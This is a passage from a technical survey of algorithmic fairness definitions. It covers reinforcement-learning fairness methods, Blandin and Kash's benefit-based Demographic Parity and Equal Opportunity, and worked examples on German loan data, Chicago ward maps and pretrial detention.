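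With more than two groups, the bias depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so the program's target can switch abruptly from one group to another during training. Xu and colleagues replace the bias with a smooth approximation that takes every group into account. For M groups, the approximation exceeds the true bias by at most 2 log(M)/β, where β controls the smoothing. Their experiment with five groups used β = 20, so the excess could be as large as 0.16. This is large compared with the biases they report, but the approximation is still lowest when all the rates are equal, so it doesn't misdirect the program.

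### Results in three simulations

Xu and colleagues tested their method in simulations of three tasks:

- In lending, applicants from two groups arrive one at a time, and one group starts with lower credit scores. When an applicant repays a loan, their group's scores improve. The measure is pooled Equal Opportunity.
- In disease control, the program vaccinates at most one person per step in a social network. A group's rate is its vaccinations divided by its new infections.
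- In attention allocation, the program divides 30 units of attention among five sites, and a site's rate is the share of its incidents that the program discovers. Incidents become rarer at sites that receive attention and more common at sites that receive none.

They compared it with three other versions of PPO. One ignores fairness, one subtracts a penalty from the reward when the bias so far is too high, and one, called A-PPO, discourages actions that would increase the bias at the next step.

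In lending, their method reached a bias of 0.02. This was 87.5% lower than the bias of the version that ignores fairness, which implies about 0.16 for that version, and more than 75% lower than the bias of the other two. In disease control, their method reached a bias of 0.01 and earned as much reward as the version that ignores fairness. The reward penalty reached the same bias but earned much less reward. In attention allocation, their method had the lowest bias and the highest reward.

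These results depend on the difficulty of the simulations, and Xu and colleagues had made the disease and attention tasks harder than the originals. In the original disease task, all three fairness methods had almost the same low bias. In the original attention task, even the version that ignores fairness had a bias of only about 0.05. None of the three rivals minimises summed gaps, so we can't tell from the experiments how often the 101-applicant problem would matter in practice. The effect of fairness on reward also varied, with a larger α raising the reward in lending and lowering it in disease control. A very large α could make the bias rise again.

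### Raising a rate by losing applicants

A bank can raise a group's approval rate without lending to anyone new. Suppose it approves 50 of 100 applicants from group Z=0 and 100 of 120 from group Z=1, rates of 50% and 83%. If it then deters 40 of the applicants it would have refused in group Z=0, perhaps by demanding more paperwork, it approves 50 of 60 and the rates are equal. The gradient pushes towards this because every refused application lowers the group's rate. The bank could also lower group Z=1's rate to 50% by encouraging 80 more applications that it will refuse, so that it approves 100 of 200.

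Stepwise parity has the same weakness if the bank computes its rates among applicants. Wen and colleagues' definition avoids it by averaging over everyone in the group, whether or not they apply at a given step. The 50 loans in group Z=0 would still be divided by 100 people. But this definition treats people who don't want a loan as if the bank had refused them.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem that a policy, unlike a classifier, can influence future demand. They propose adding a multiple of the disadvantaged group's demand to the objective, which is easy because demand is a sum over steps. They left this addition out of their experiments and saw no dramatic fall in demand. In lending, the number of qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group fell slightly, while approvals rose a lot.

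Attention allocation is a less reassuring case, because the bias fell largely as incidents became rarer at the worst-served site and more common at the best-served one. The first change is welcome, but the second is a poor way to achieve equality, even though the program missed fewer incidents overall than the alternatives. The right correction depends on what demand represents, since a fall in a group's qualified applicants should worry a lender, while a fall in its infections is good news for a health agency.

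### Equal features in the long run

A bank can equalise approval rates by setting a lower cut-off for one group without changing the difference in credit scores between groups. For this reason, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish short-term fairness, which concerns decisions, from long-term fairness, which they define as groups having the same distribution of features at a long-term state.

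They measure the difference between the distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance, d. For credit scores, d is the smallest average number of points people's scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If a decision rule's approval probability never changes by more than l per point, the gap in Demographic Parity is at most l × d. For example, if d is 10 points and the approval probability changes by at most one percentage point per score point, the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Hu and colleagues derive a similar bound for Equal Opportunity, assuming that the groups are equally likely to be qualified.

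The bound doesn't cover a rule with a sharp cut-off. If everyone in one group scores 599 and everyone in the other scores 600, the distance is only 1, but a bank that requires 600 approves all of one group and none of the other. The bound also doesn't cover a rule that uses group membership directly, although Hu and colleagues allow their policies to do so. A bank could also achieve feature parity through harm, by ruining the better-off group's credit scores.

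Their algorithm switches a decision to the fairer option when the policy is nearly undecided. It also penalises growth in d when the short-term gap is too large, and rewards a reduction in d when the gap is small. They tested it in a lending simulation and measured Equal Opportunity over the latest 300 steps. Their method kept the gap below 0.1, as did A-PPO and a bank that imposed Equal Opportunity at every step, and all three earned similar rewards. Under their method the groups' credit scores moved closer together, but under A-PPO they drifted further apart even though its lending decisions stayed close to equal.

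Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier proposed a causal definition that also concerns the end of the period. The definition measures how much a person's group affects the decision at a chosen final step, through the person's features and all the earlier decisions. A policy could satisfy this definition after years of unequal treatment, so they add a separate fairness constraint at every step. They justify this constraint by citing laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lending decisions influenced by race, age or religion.

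### Sliding windows and individual decisions

In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) combine these forms. They compute Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity over a sliding window of recent decisions, pooling the counts within the window as in pooled parity. After each decision, the program receives the negative of the absolute gap as an extra reward, and these rewards accumulate over the episode like summed gaps. In the 101-applicant example, a window would reveal the disparity only if it covered both steps. Cimpean and colleagues warn that fairness over a long window does not guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it, or vice versa.

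They tested several window lengths in simulations of hiring and credit card fraud detection. In hiring, the length made little difference to the group criteria. In fraud detection, longer windows gave better group fairness, which they attribute to the program having more time to correct earlier unfairness. Chance may explain part of the improvement. If a program approves each person with probability 1/2, the average absolute gap between the groups' approval rates is about 0.13 in a window with 20 people from each group and 0.025 in a window with 500 from each, although the program treats both groups identically.

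Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, require fairness for each individual at every step. The probability of each action must be what it would have been if the person had belonged to another group, with their past treatment and all unexplained influences on them unchanged. If those influences have the same distribution in every group, this condition implies stepwise Demographic Parity, because nothing that affects the decision is then related to the group. Stepwise Demographic Parity doesn't imply this condition, because equal rates don't determine who is chosen within each group.

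To measure violations, they average over people and steps the share of decisions that would have been different in another group. A difference in one direction can't offset a difference in the other, so the average is zero only if no decision would change. They applied this to a study of 207 patients at risk of misusing opioids, in which a program chose each week between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, the results were:

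| Policy | Share of decisions that would change | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.46 | 57.26 |
| Ignores ethnicity | 0.17 | 57.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.10 | 57.26 |
| Random choice | 0 | 56.92 |

The values differ by less than their standard deviations of about 0.7, so these data don't show how much requiring fairness lowers the value. For sex, the policy that ignored the attribute did slightly better than the new method (0.06 against 0.09). Nobody can observe how a patient would have fared in another group, so Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the shares with the same procedure their method uses to remove unfairness.

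## A general Demographic Parity based on benefit

Researchers have applied Demographic Parity to cluster membership, distances, returns and approval rates over time, with a new definition for each. Blandin and Kash offer a single definition for all these settings, based on benefit, meaning how good the result of a decision rule is for the person it affects. The analyst chooses a measure of benefit to suit each application.

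### The framework

Blandin and Kash describe a decision problem by seven components, written as the tuple (I, Z, M, W, C, τ, ρ):

- I is the set of a person's attributes, apart from their group, that affect what a decision does to them or to the decision-maker. For a university applicant, I could include grades and also family income, because a rejection may do more harm to someone with fewer other options.
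- Z is the person's group.
- M is the set of available decision rules, such as all possible classifiers or all possible policies.
- W is the benefit that a person can expect under a given rule in M.
- C is the cost that the decision-maker can expect from applying that rule to that person.
- τ is the least benefit that counts as a good outcome for the person.
- ρ is the greatest cost that counts as a good outcome for the decision-maker.

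A rule satisfies Demographic Parity if people in each group have the same chance of a good outcome:

P(W ≥ τ | Z=0) = P(W ≥ τ | Z=1)

With more than two groups, the equation must hold for every pair. C and ρ don't appear in it, because they matter only for Equal Opportunity, where they help determine who is qualified (Γ=1).

The equation contains no prediction or true label, so it can be used for problems that have neither. W depends on the whole rule, not only on the decision about one person, so the equation can also cover cases such as electoral districts.

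Blandin and Kash also give an alternative version without a threshold, which compares average benefits:

E[W | Z=0] = E[W | Z=1]

One version can hold while the other fails. Suppose a bank makes two decisions about each applicant, and W is the number of loans the applicant gets. The bank gives two loans to half of group Z=0 and none to the other half, and it gives everyone in group Z=1 one loan. The average W is 1 in both groups, so the second version holds. But if τ=1, 50% of group Z=0 and 100% of group Z=1 have a good outcome. If τ=2, the figures are 50% and 0%, so group Z=1 is now worse off.

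Blandin and Kash prefer the threshold version. It is closer to the definition for classifiers, and a few extreme values can't dominate it as they can dominate an average. It also needs less information, since the analyst only has to decide which outcomes are good, not how good each one is. In an earlier version of the paper, they also say that a threshold separates the effect of a decision from the question of what is acceptable. For example, two regions could both measure benefit by income but disagree about what income is high enough. Blandin and Kash also consider requiring the whole distribution of W to be the same in each group, but this is much stricter and may be impossible for some measures of benefit.

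Even the threshold version may be impossible to satisfy, since it has no counterpart to the constant classifier, which guarantees a solution in classification. If each person receives the same benefit under every rule in M, no choice of rule can change a gap between groups. Blandin and Kash consider this a strength, because they think a definition ought to show when none of the available rules is fair. In that case, they say, the decision-maker might do better to look for remedies outside M.

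### Classifiers and MDPs as special cases

The table shows how to fill in the components for a classifier and for an MDP.

| | Classifier | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| I | Features X and true label Y | Starting state, apart from the group |
| M | All classifiers | All policies |
| W | Ŷ | Expected discounted sum of w |
| C | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one | Minus the expected discounted sum of R |
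| τ | 1 | The analyst's choice |
| ρ | 0 | The analyst's choice |

For a classifier, substituting W=Ŷ and τ=1 gives

P(Ŷ ≥ 1 | Z=0) = P(Ŷ ≥ 1 | Z=1)

Since Ŷ is either 0 or 1, Ŷ≥1 means the same as Ŷ=1, which gives the original definition. The version that compares averages gives the same result, because the average of Ŷ is the fraction of 1s. The same components turn the general Equal Opportunity into the classifier version.

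Setting W=Ŷ makes explicit the assumption that approval benefits everyone who gets it. An analyst who disagrees can choose a different W. Suppose W is 1 for a loan the applicant repays, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a default, with τ=1. Rule A, from the first section's table of 200 loan applicants, satisfies the classifier definition but fails the benefit-based one, because only 20% of group Z=0 get a loan they repay, compared with 48% of group Z=1.

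In an MDP, W becomes a return, calculated from the benefit w at each step instead of the decision-maker's reward:

W = E[w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …]

Like Wen and colleagues, Blandin and Kash assume that a person's group never changes. The number of loans in the two-decision example is a return of this kind, with w=1 for each loan and no discounting.

Apart from the factor 1−γ, this is the benefit that Wen and colleagues use. The factor doesn't affect whether two averages are equal, but it changes the scale of τ. Wen and colleagues compare averages, so their Demographic Parity is a case of the second version, although Blandin and Kash describe it as equivalent to their own threshold definition. The two-decision example satisfies the second version but not the first.

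Because W is an expected value, the threshold version doesn't account for luck. In Wen and colleagues' coin-flip example, half the minority end up with nothing, but each of them faces the same coin flip and so has W=1/2, the same as everyone in the majority. With τ=1/2, everyone in both groups counts as having a good outcome.

### Earlier measures of benefit

The term "benefit" comes from *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), where it measures how far a person's predicted outcome exceeds the one they deserve, for example Ŷ−Y. Someone who gets a loan (Ŷ=1) and defaults (Y=0) therefore has the highest benefit under this definition, but the lowest in Blandin and Kash's lending experiment.

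Heidari and colleagues ask which decision rule a cautious person would choose without knowing whose place they would take. This standard doesn't require equal benefits. Suppose one rule gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Four of the five are better off under the second rule, though it is less equal, and the other loses only 0.02. To compare rules, they raise each benefit to a power between 0 and 1, so that gains count for less the more a person already has, and then take the average. With a power of 1/2, the first rule scores 0.89 and the second 1.00. When they trained programs to keep this average above a minimum, higher minimums consistently narrowed the gaps between groups' error rates. The effect on Demographic Parity depended on the task.

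*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) measures how a loan changes the borrower's credit score. In its simulations, the score rises by 75 points after repayment, falls by 150 after a default and stays the same after a refusal. Rule A approves both groups at the same rate, but with these numbers it lowers the average score in group Z=0 by 30 points, since (20×75 − 30×150)/100 = −30, and raises it by 33 points in group Z=1.

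On average, a loan raises the credit score of an applicant whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, so if it only maximises profit, it rejects everyone whose score a loan would lower on average. Demographic Parity can make the bank lend to people in one group whose chance of repaying is below two thirds. Liu and colleagues used the same American credit scores as Hardt and colleagues and found that parity made this bank lend to so many black applicants that their average score fell. Parity did not have this effect when a default cost the bank ten times the profit on a repaid loan. Equal Opportunity did not lower their average score in either case.

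Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, treat positive predictions as goods that a planner shares out, and measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive one. They study support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. For these classifiers, they prove that tightening a limit on the gap between groups can leave both groups worse off.

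Replacing predictions with benefits doesn't solve this problem, since a decision-maker can still close the gap by reducing the better-off group's benefit. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards*, a follow-up to Blandin and Kash's framework, addresses this by having a reinforcement learning program jointly optimize for a high return for the decision-maker, a high benefit for individuals and a small gap between groups.

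Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, in *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), and Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah (2020) independently proposed equal welfare as a general criterion for classifiers before Blandin and Kash did. Both teams showed that it includes several earlier criteria. Blandin and Kash extend the idea to clustering and reinforcement learning, and add a general test of who is qualified.

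### An experiment on German loans

Blandin and Kash compared six classification algorithms on 1,000 German loan records to show that the choice of W matters in practice. The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which labels each borrower a good or bad credit risk. It assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad risk, 1 to refusing a good risk, and 0 to a correct decision. Blandin and Kash treat every bad risk as someone who would default.

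Two of the algorithms, a decision tree and an SVM, are designed only for accuracy. Three others (a decision tree, an SVM and logistic regression) first adjust the data so that each feature has the same distribution for women and men. The sixth adds a fairness constraint to the training. For tenfold cross-validation, Blandin and Kash split the records into ten parts and tested each algorithm on each part after training it on the other nine.

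They assume that applicants and lenders have the same interests, so W=−C. An applicant's benefit is −5 for a default, −1 for a wrongful refusal and 0 for a correct decision. They set τ=−1, so every outcome except a default counts as good. They measure fairness as the smaller of the two ratios between women's and men's rates of good outcomes, so 1 means perfect parity.

The lender appeared to face a trade-off between cost and fairness under the classifier versions of Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity, but not under the utility version. When Blandin and Kash write that fairness is "positively correlated with cost", they mean that fairer algorithms were cheaper, since their graphs place cheaper algorithms higher and fairer ones further right. The result is clearer in the earlier version of the paper, which compares only four algorithms. There, the SVMs were more accurate and did better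 on both classifier criteria, but the decision trees cost less and did better on the utility criterion. A lender who cares about cost and uses the utility criterion would therefore choose a decision tree.

The result depends heavily on τ. With τ=−1, a good applicant whom the lender refuses counts as having a good outcome. A lender who refuses everybody causes no defaults, so both groups have a good-outcome rate of 100% and parity is perfect. The next table applies the same costs to the 200 loan applicants from the first section. Each pair of percentages gives group Z=0 first, then group Z=1.

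| | Rule A | Rule B | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50%, 50% | 35%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Good outcome if τ=−1 (no default) | 70%, 98% | 97%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| Good outcome if τ=0 (correct decision) | 50%, 86% | 89%, 86% | 60%, 40% |
| Total cost | 192 | 45 | 100 |

With τ=−1, the utility criterion detects the harm that Rule A does to group Z=0, which the approval rates don't show. By this criterion, Rule B is almost perfectly fair, but refusing everyone is fairer still. With τ=0, refusing everyone fails the criterion, because group Z=1 contains more good applicants for the lender to turn away.

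This choice of τ also helps explain why the trade-off disappeared. Default is the only outcome that counts against fairness, and each one adds 5 to the cost. When defaults become rare, the cost tends to fall and both groups' rates approach 100%, so their ratio approaches 1. An algorithm can improve on both measures by approving fewer people. The ratio is also insensitive when most outcomes are good. If 10% of women and 5% of men get loans on which they default, women suffer this harm twice as often, but the ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95.

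A more basic problem is that the two groups in the experiment were not women and men. *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected edition of the data, reported severe errors in the original coding. One variable combines sex with marital status and has the same code for single men as for women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample's compilers deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank usually had. The experiment still shows that changing the criterion can change the ranking of algorithms, but it is not evidence about how any of them treats women.

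### Chicago's wards

Blandin and Kash's clustering example compares two maps that divide Chicago into 50 wards. A commission of 13 people drew the People's Map to give more power to historically marginalised communities. The city council rejected it in favour of the Rules Committee Map, which took effect in May 2023. The voters are the points, the wards are the clusters, and the groups are black, Hispanic and white citizens of voting age, as counted in the 2020 census. Blandin and Kash try three measures of benefit, each chosen to address a weakness in the previous one.

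The first is balance, which they define as the number of people in a ward's smallest group divided by the number of other people in the ward. Everyone in the ward gets this value as their benefit. Ward 1 of the People's Map is 52.14% black, 4.19% Hispanic and 42.82% white, so its balance is 4.19/95.81, or 0.044. The usual extension of balance to several groups instead compares the smallest group with the largest, which would give 4.19/52.14, or 0.080.

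No ward on either map has a balance above 0.25. (Blandin and Kash put the limit at 0.20, but by their own figures ward 16 of the People's Map reaches 0.24.) If τ is above 0.25, nobody has a good outcome, so both maps satisfy parity trivially. Blandin and Kash's main objection is that they can't think of a reason a voter would want a balanced ward. Like Abbasi and colleagues, they warn that balance can let one group win most or all of the wards.

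The second measure is the share of people in the voter's ward who belong to the voter's group. In ward 1, this is 0.521 for a black voter, 0.042 for a Hispanic voter and 0.428 for a white voter. Blandin and Kash call this representative clustering, after Abbasi and colleagues' definition, though their measure counts people instead of measuring distances. (Blandin and Kash's earlier version used the same formula to represent balanced clustering.) They set τ=0.5, so a good outcome means living in a ward where one's own group is the majority.

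A majority of citizens may not be a majority of voters, so the third measure takes account of turnout. Blandin and Kash use rates from the 2020 presidential election, which were 62.6% for black citizens, 53.7% for Hispanic citizens and 70.9% for white citizens. For every 100 citizens in ward 1, the expected numbers of voters are

- black: 52.14 × 0.626 = 32.64
- Hispanic: 4.19 × 0.537 = 2.25
- white: 42.82 × 0.709 = 30.36

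These add up to 65.25, so the black share is 32.64/65.25, or 50.02%. The Hispanic share is 3.4% and the white share is 46.5%. Black voters keep their majority only because the calculation leaves out the 0.85% of citizens who belong to none of the three groups. If even 4% of those people voted, the black share would fall below half.

The next table shows the percentage of each group with a good outcome when τ=0.5, calculated as before but for all 50 wards on each map, using Blandin and Kash's census figures. When turnout is included, the calculation again counts only the three groups' voters.

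| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of citizens, People's Map | 76% | 62% | 70% |
| Majority of citizens, Rules Committee Map | 78% | 56% | 69% |
| Majority of voters, People's Map | 76% | 36% | 81% |
| Majority of voters, Rules Committee Map | 78% | 43% | 80% |

Blandin and Kash observe that the People's Map looks fairer by the second measure. Its largest gap between groups is 14 percentage points, compared with 22 on the Rules Committee Map. They point out that Hispanic citizens do much worse than the other two groups once turnout is included. The largest gap is then wider on the People's Map, at 45 points, than on the Rules Committee Map, where it is less than 40.

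The reversal happens because the People's Map has many narrow Hispanic majorities. Hispanic people make up at least half of the citizens in 13 of its wards, but at least half of the expected voters in only 7. On the Rules Committee Map, the number falls from 11 to 8. Assuming 60% turnout among everyone outside the three groups changes the percentages but not the order of the maps. The turnout rates are a weaker part of the analysis, because they come from a presidential election and may not apply to a vote for a ward's representative.

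Blandin and Kash decline to say which map is fairer or which measure of benefit is best. They note that none of their measures accounts for whether a map keeps neighbourhoods together, which was one of the main aims of the People's Map. They conclude that well-meaning people can choose a policy that violates their own principles if they don't think carefully about the outcomes they want. To specify W and τ, people have to state what they consider a good outcome. They may still disagree about that, but Blandin and Kash see this as an advantage, because the debate can then focus on how a decision affects people, separately from what fairness requires.

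## Equal Opportunity when decisions change who is qualified

For a classifier, Equal Opportunity compares only people with Y=1. This makes sense only if the decision doesn't affect Y. A judge who detains or releases defendants before trial can affect Y, because detention stops some people from offending and may lead others to offend. The judge's decisions therefore partly determine which people Equal Opportunity compares.

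### Four types of defendant

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) classifies defendants by what they would do after each decision. Here Ŷ=1 means the judge releases the defendant, and Y=1 means the defendant doesn't reoffend.

| Type | After release | After detention | When Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Doesn't reoffend | Doesn't reoffend | Always |
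| Backlash | Doesn't reoffend | Reoffends | Only after release |
| Preventable | Reoffends | Doesn't reoffend | Only after detention |
| Dangerous | Reoffends | Reoffends | Never |

The judge can't change a defendant's type, but the decision determines Y for backlash and preventable defendants. If nobody could commit a crime in detention, only the safe and preventable types would exist. Imai and Jiang keep all four types because they found new crimes by detained people in real court data.

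Blandin and Kash use the four types to show how a judge can satisfy the classifier version of Equal Opportunity unfairly. Their example has 500 imaginary defendants in each group.

| | Z=0, detained | Z=0, released | Z=1, detained | Z=1, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| Backlash | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preventable | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Dangerous | 120 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

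In each group, 300 people don't reoffend: the 200 safe defendants, the 20 backlash defendants whom the judge releases, and the 80 preventable defendants whom the judge detains. The judge releases 180 of these 300 in both groups, so Equal Opportunity holds at 60%. But the people with the best claim to release are those who wouldn't reoffend if released, namely all the safe and backlash defendants. The judge releases 180 of the 260 in group Z=0 (69%) and 180 of the 240 in group Z=1 (75%). To reach 75% in group Z=0, the judge would have to release 15 more of these defendants.

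The classifier version misses this gap because the judge's own decisions remove people from the comparison. Detention makes 40 backlash defendants in group Z=0 reoffend, so they no longer count as qualified, while only 20 drop out in group Z=1. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. (They also write that the judge releases more preventable defendants from group Z=0, but their table shows the opposite, with 10 of 90 released against 80 of 160.)

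The loophole doesn't require the groups to have different mixes of types, as they do in this table. If both groups had the mix of group Z=1, the judge could detain 40 safe and 80 preventable defendants from group Z=1, as before, but 70 safe and 30 preventable defendants from group Z=0. The judge would then release 150 of the 250 people in group Z=0 who don't reoffend, which is again 60%. The judge would have detained 30 more safe defendants from one of two identical groups, and hidden it by releasing 50 more people who go on to reoffend.

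The same fault can make a good program look unfair. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical school where teachers use a program to predict which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Every pupil with a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose 4 of 10 boys and 4 of 10 girls would fail without help, and the program identifies all eight. The four boys get tutors, so all 10 boys pass, but only 6 girls do. Among the pupils who pass, the program had predicted a pass for 6 of the 10 boys and all 6 girls. If a predicted pass is the positive outcome, the program violates Equal Opportunity, even though it correctly identified who needed help.

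Coston and colleagues found a similar distortion in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained a model to estimate the risk of another call within six months if the agency didn't investigate. The agency investigated black families' cases more often, and investigation lowered the risk, so the model's accuracy seemed to differ by race when they compared its predictions with what actually happened. The predicted risks were about right for both black and white families when compared with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation.

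A program can therefore satisfy Equal Opportunity on past data and violate it in use. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) prove in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this can happen even if exactly the same kinds of people apply, because the program changes decisions and the decisions change Y. The more influence the program has, the larger the effect can be. Demographic Parity of predictions doesn't have this problem, because its equation doesn't contain Y.

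### Qualification as possible mutual benefit

Blandin and Kash replace Y with Γ, which depends on what could have happened. They start from ordinary examples of Equal Opportunity, such as a skilled candidate who applies for a job. The candidate gains from being hired, and the employer gains from hiring someone competent. They conclude that a person is qualified if some decision would be good for both sides. Formally, Γ=1 if M, the set of available decision rules, contains a rule that would give this person

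W ≥ τ and C ≤ ρ

and Γ=0 otherwise. W is the person's expected benefit and C is the decision-maker's expected cost. The rule can be a different one for each person, and it doesn't have to be the rule that the decision-maker actually uses. Utility Equal Opportunity then requires

P(W ≥ τ | Γ=1, Z=0) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ=1, Z=1)

where W is now the benefit under the rule in use. As with Demographic Parity, an alternative version compares the average benefits, E[W | Γ=1, Z=0] and E[W | Γ=1, Z=1]. Blandin and Kash offer this as one possible generalisation of Equal Opportunity and accept that there could be others.

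With the classifier's components from the previous section, the definition reduces to the original one. A good outcome is Ŷ=1 for the person and a correct prediction for the decision-maker, so Γ=1 if some classifier correctly predicts 1 for the person. That prediction is correct only if Y=1, so Γ=1 implies Y=1. Conversely, if Y=1, the classifier that predicts 1 for everybody is correct about this person, so Γ=1. Therefore Γ=Y, and since W ≥ τ means Ŷ=1, the equation becomes the classifier version.

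In the judge's case, Blandin and Kash set W to 1 for release and 0 for detention, and C to 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 otherwise, with τ=1 and ρ=0. A defendant is then qualified if they wouldn't reoffend after being released. Safe and backlash defendants are qualified. Preventable defendants aren't, because release benefits only them and detention benefits only the judge. Dangerous defendants aren't either, because they reoffend whatever the judge does. The judge is therefore unfair under this criterion, because 180/260 doesn't equal 180/240. Detaining a backlash defendant no longer improves the judge's figures, because the defendant still counts as qualified (Γ=1).

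Coston and colleagues had already reached the same condition for this example by defining fairness in terms of the outcome under a baseline decision, such as release. One of their criteria, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal release rates among people who wouldn't reoffend if released, and also among people who would. Utility Equal Opportunity is the first of these two requirements. Because it is derived from benefit and cost, it can also apply to problems with many possible decisions and no obvious baseline.

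### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang propose a different remedy. They argue that a judge shouldn't discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Principal fairness therefore requires equal release rates within each type:

P(Ŷ=1 | type, Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | type, Z=1) for all four types

Blandin and Kash's judge also violates this, releasing 33% of backlash defendants in group Z=0 but 50% in group Z=1, and 11% of preventable defendants in group Z=0 but 50% in group Z=1.

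Principal fairness doesn't guarantee utility Equal Opportunity, although it imposes more conditions and Blandin and Kash describe it as stricter than Equal Opportunity. Imai and Jiang's numerical example is a counterexample. In both of its groups, the judge releases 80% of safe defendants, 50% of backlash and preventable defendants, and 20% of dangerous ones, so principal fairness holds. One group has 150 safe and 60 backlash defendants, and the judge releases 120 + 30 = 150 of these 210, or 71%. The other has 200 safe and 40 backlash defendants, and the judge releases 160 + 20 = 180 of these 240, or 75%. Because these rates differ, the example doesn't satisfy Blandin and Kash's criterion, although they cite it as one that does.

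The two criteria disagree here because backlash defendants make up more of one group, and the judge releases them less often than safe ones. Imai and Jiang could reply that the judge treats defendants of the same type alike in both groups, so the gap comes from the make-up of the groups. But release is the better decision for both types, and detaining a backlash defendant causes a crime that wouldn't otherwise happen, so the judge has no good reason to release backlash defendants less often. One group also bears more of the harm. The utility criterion is therefore more convincing in this case. If there were no backlash defendants, everyone with Γ=1 would be safe, and principal fairness would imply utility Equal Opportunity.

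Utility Equal Opportunity doesn't imply principal fairness either, since it sets no condition on preventable or dangerous defendants. Blandin and Kash prefer it for that reason. They see no need to equalise release rates among dangerous defendants, whose release is undesirable anyway. This argument is weaker than it looks because dangerous defendants reoffend whether they are detained or released. A judge could detain every dangerous defendant from one group, release every one from the other, and still satisfy Utility Equal Opportunity.

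Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to the effects of both principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. They consider a college that has limited places and values both graduation and diversity. A lottery for places would satisfy both fairness criteria. But they prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that meets either criterion produces fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some policy that violates it.

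Counting conditions suggests why, and also why utility Equal Opportunity may escape the objection. An efficient college would set one cut-off for each of two groups, so it has two numbers to choose. The cut-offs must fill the available places and give applicants who would graduate the same admission rate in both groups. Two cut-offs can usually meet these two conditions. Counterfactual equalized odds adds a third, equal admission rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate, which the same two cut-offs could meet only by coincidence.

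### Estimating who would have been qualified

No record shows a defendant's type, because the court sees what a defendant does after the decision the judge made, but not what they would have done after the other one. To calculate utility Equal Opportunity, the court can count the 180 people in each group whom the judge released and who didn't reoffend. It has to estimate only how many people in each group, including those detained, wouldn't reoffend if released.

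Coston and colleagues estimate such numbers from people with the same features who received the baseline decision. If 70% of released defendants with a certain record don't reoffend, the method assumes that 70% of detained defendants with that record wouldn't have reoffended if released. This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of defendant had some chance of release. An unrecorded detail that a judge noticed in court would bias the result if it influenced both.

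Principal fairness requires more information. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that, in general, even unlimited data can't settle whether it holds. In Blandin and Kash's group Z=0, an ideal experiment that released or detained people at random would show that 260 of the 500 wouldn't reoffend after release and 290 wouldn't after detention. These totals fit the true numbers, 200 safe and 60 backlash defendants, but they also fit 260 safe and no backlash defendants, or 50 safe and 210 backlash. The experiment does establish that 260 people have Γ=1, which is all that the utility criterion needs.

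*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) avoids the difficulty by defining fairness with only one of the two possible outcomes. Imai and Jiang instead assume that detention never makes anyone more likely to reoffend. This rules out the backlash type, and the totals then determine the other three. The assumption is false in Blandin and Kash's example, but the experiment wouldn't reveal this, and the court would count all 260 people as safe.

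A court could use estimates of this kind to evaluate an algorithm by its effect on human decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes a test for a risk score that judges see before they decide. For each type of defendant, researchers estimate the largest gap between groups' decision rates, with and without the score. If the score makes judges fairer, the gap should be no larger when they see it than when they don't.

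### Qualification fixed at the start

When a lender makes several decisions about the same person, the true label can change between them. Wen and colleagues avoid this by checking qualification once, in the starting state. If Y₀=1 means that a person is qualified at the start, their Equal Opportunity requires

E[W | Y₀=1, Z=0] = E[W | Y₀=1, Z=1]

where W is the benefit over the whole episode, as in their Demographic Parity. In their loan model, an applicant is qualified if their true chance of repaying is at least a chosen cut-off. The bank may treat everyone else as it likes.

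They tested this definition in the same loan simulation as Demographic Parity, again with a limit of 0.1 on the gap.

| Bank | Bank's reward | Gap among qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignores dynamics | 10.43 | 0.11 |
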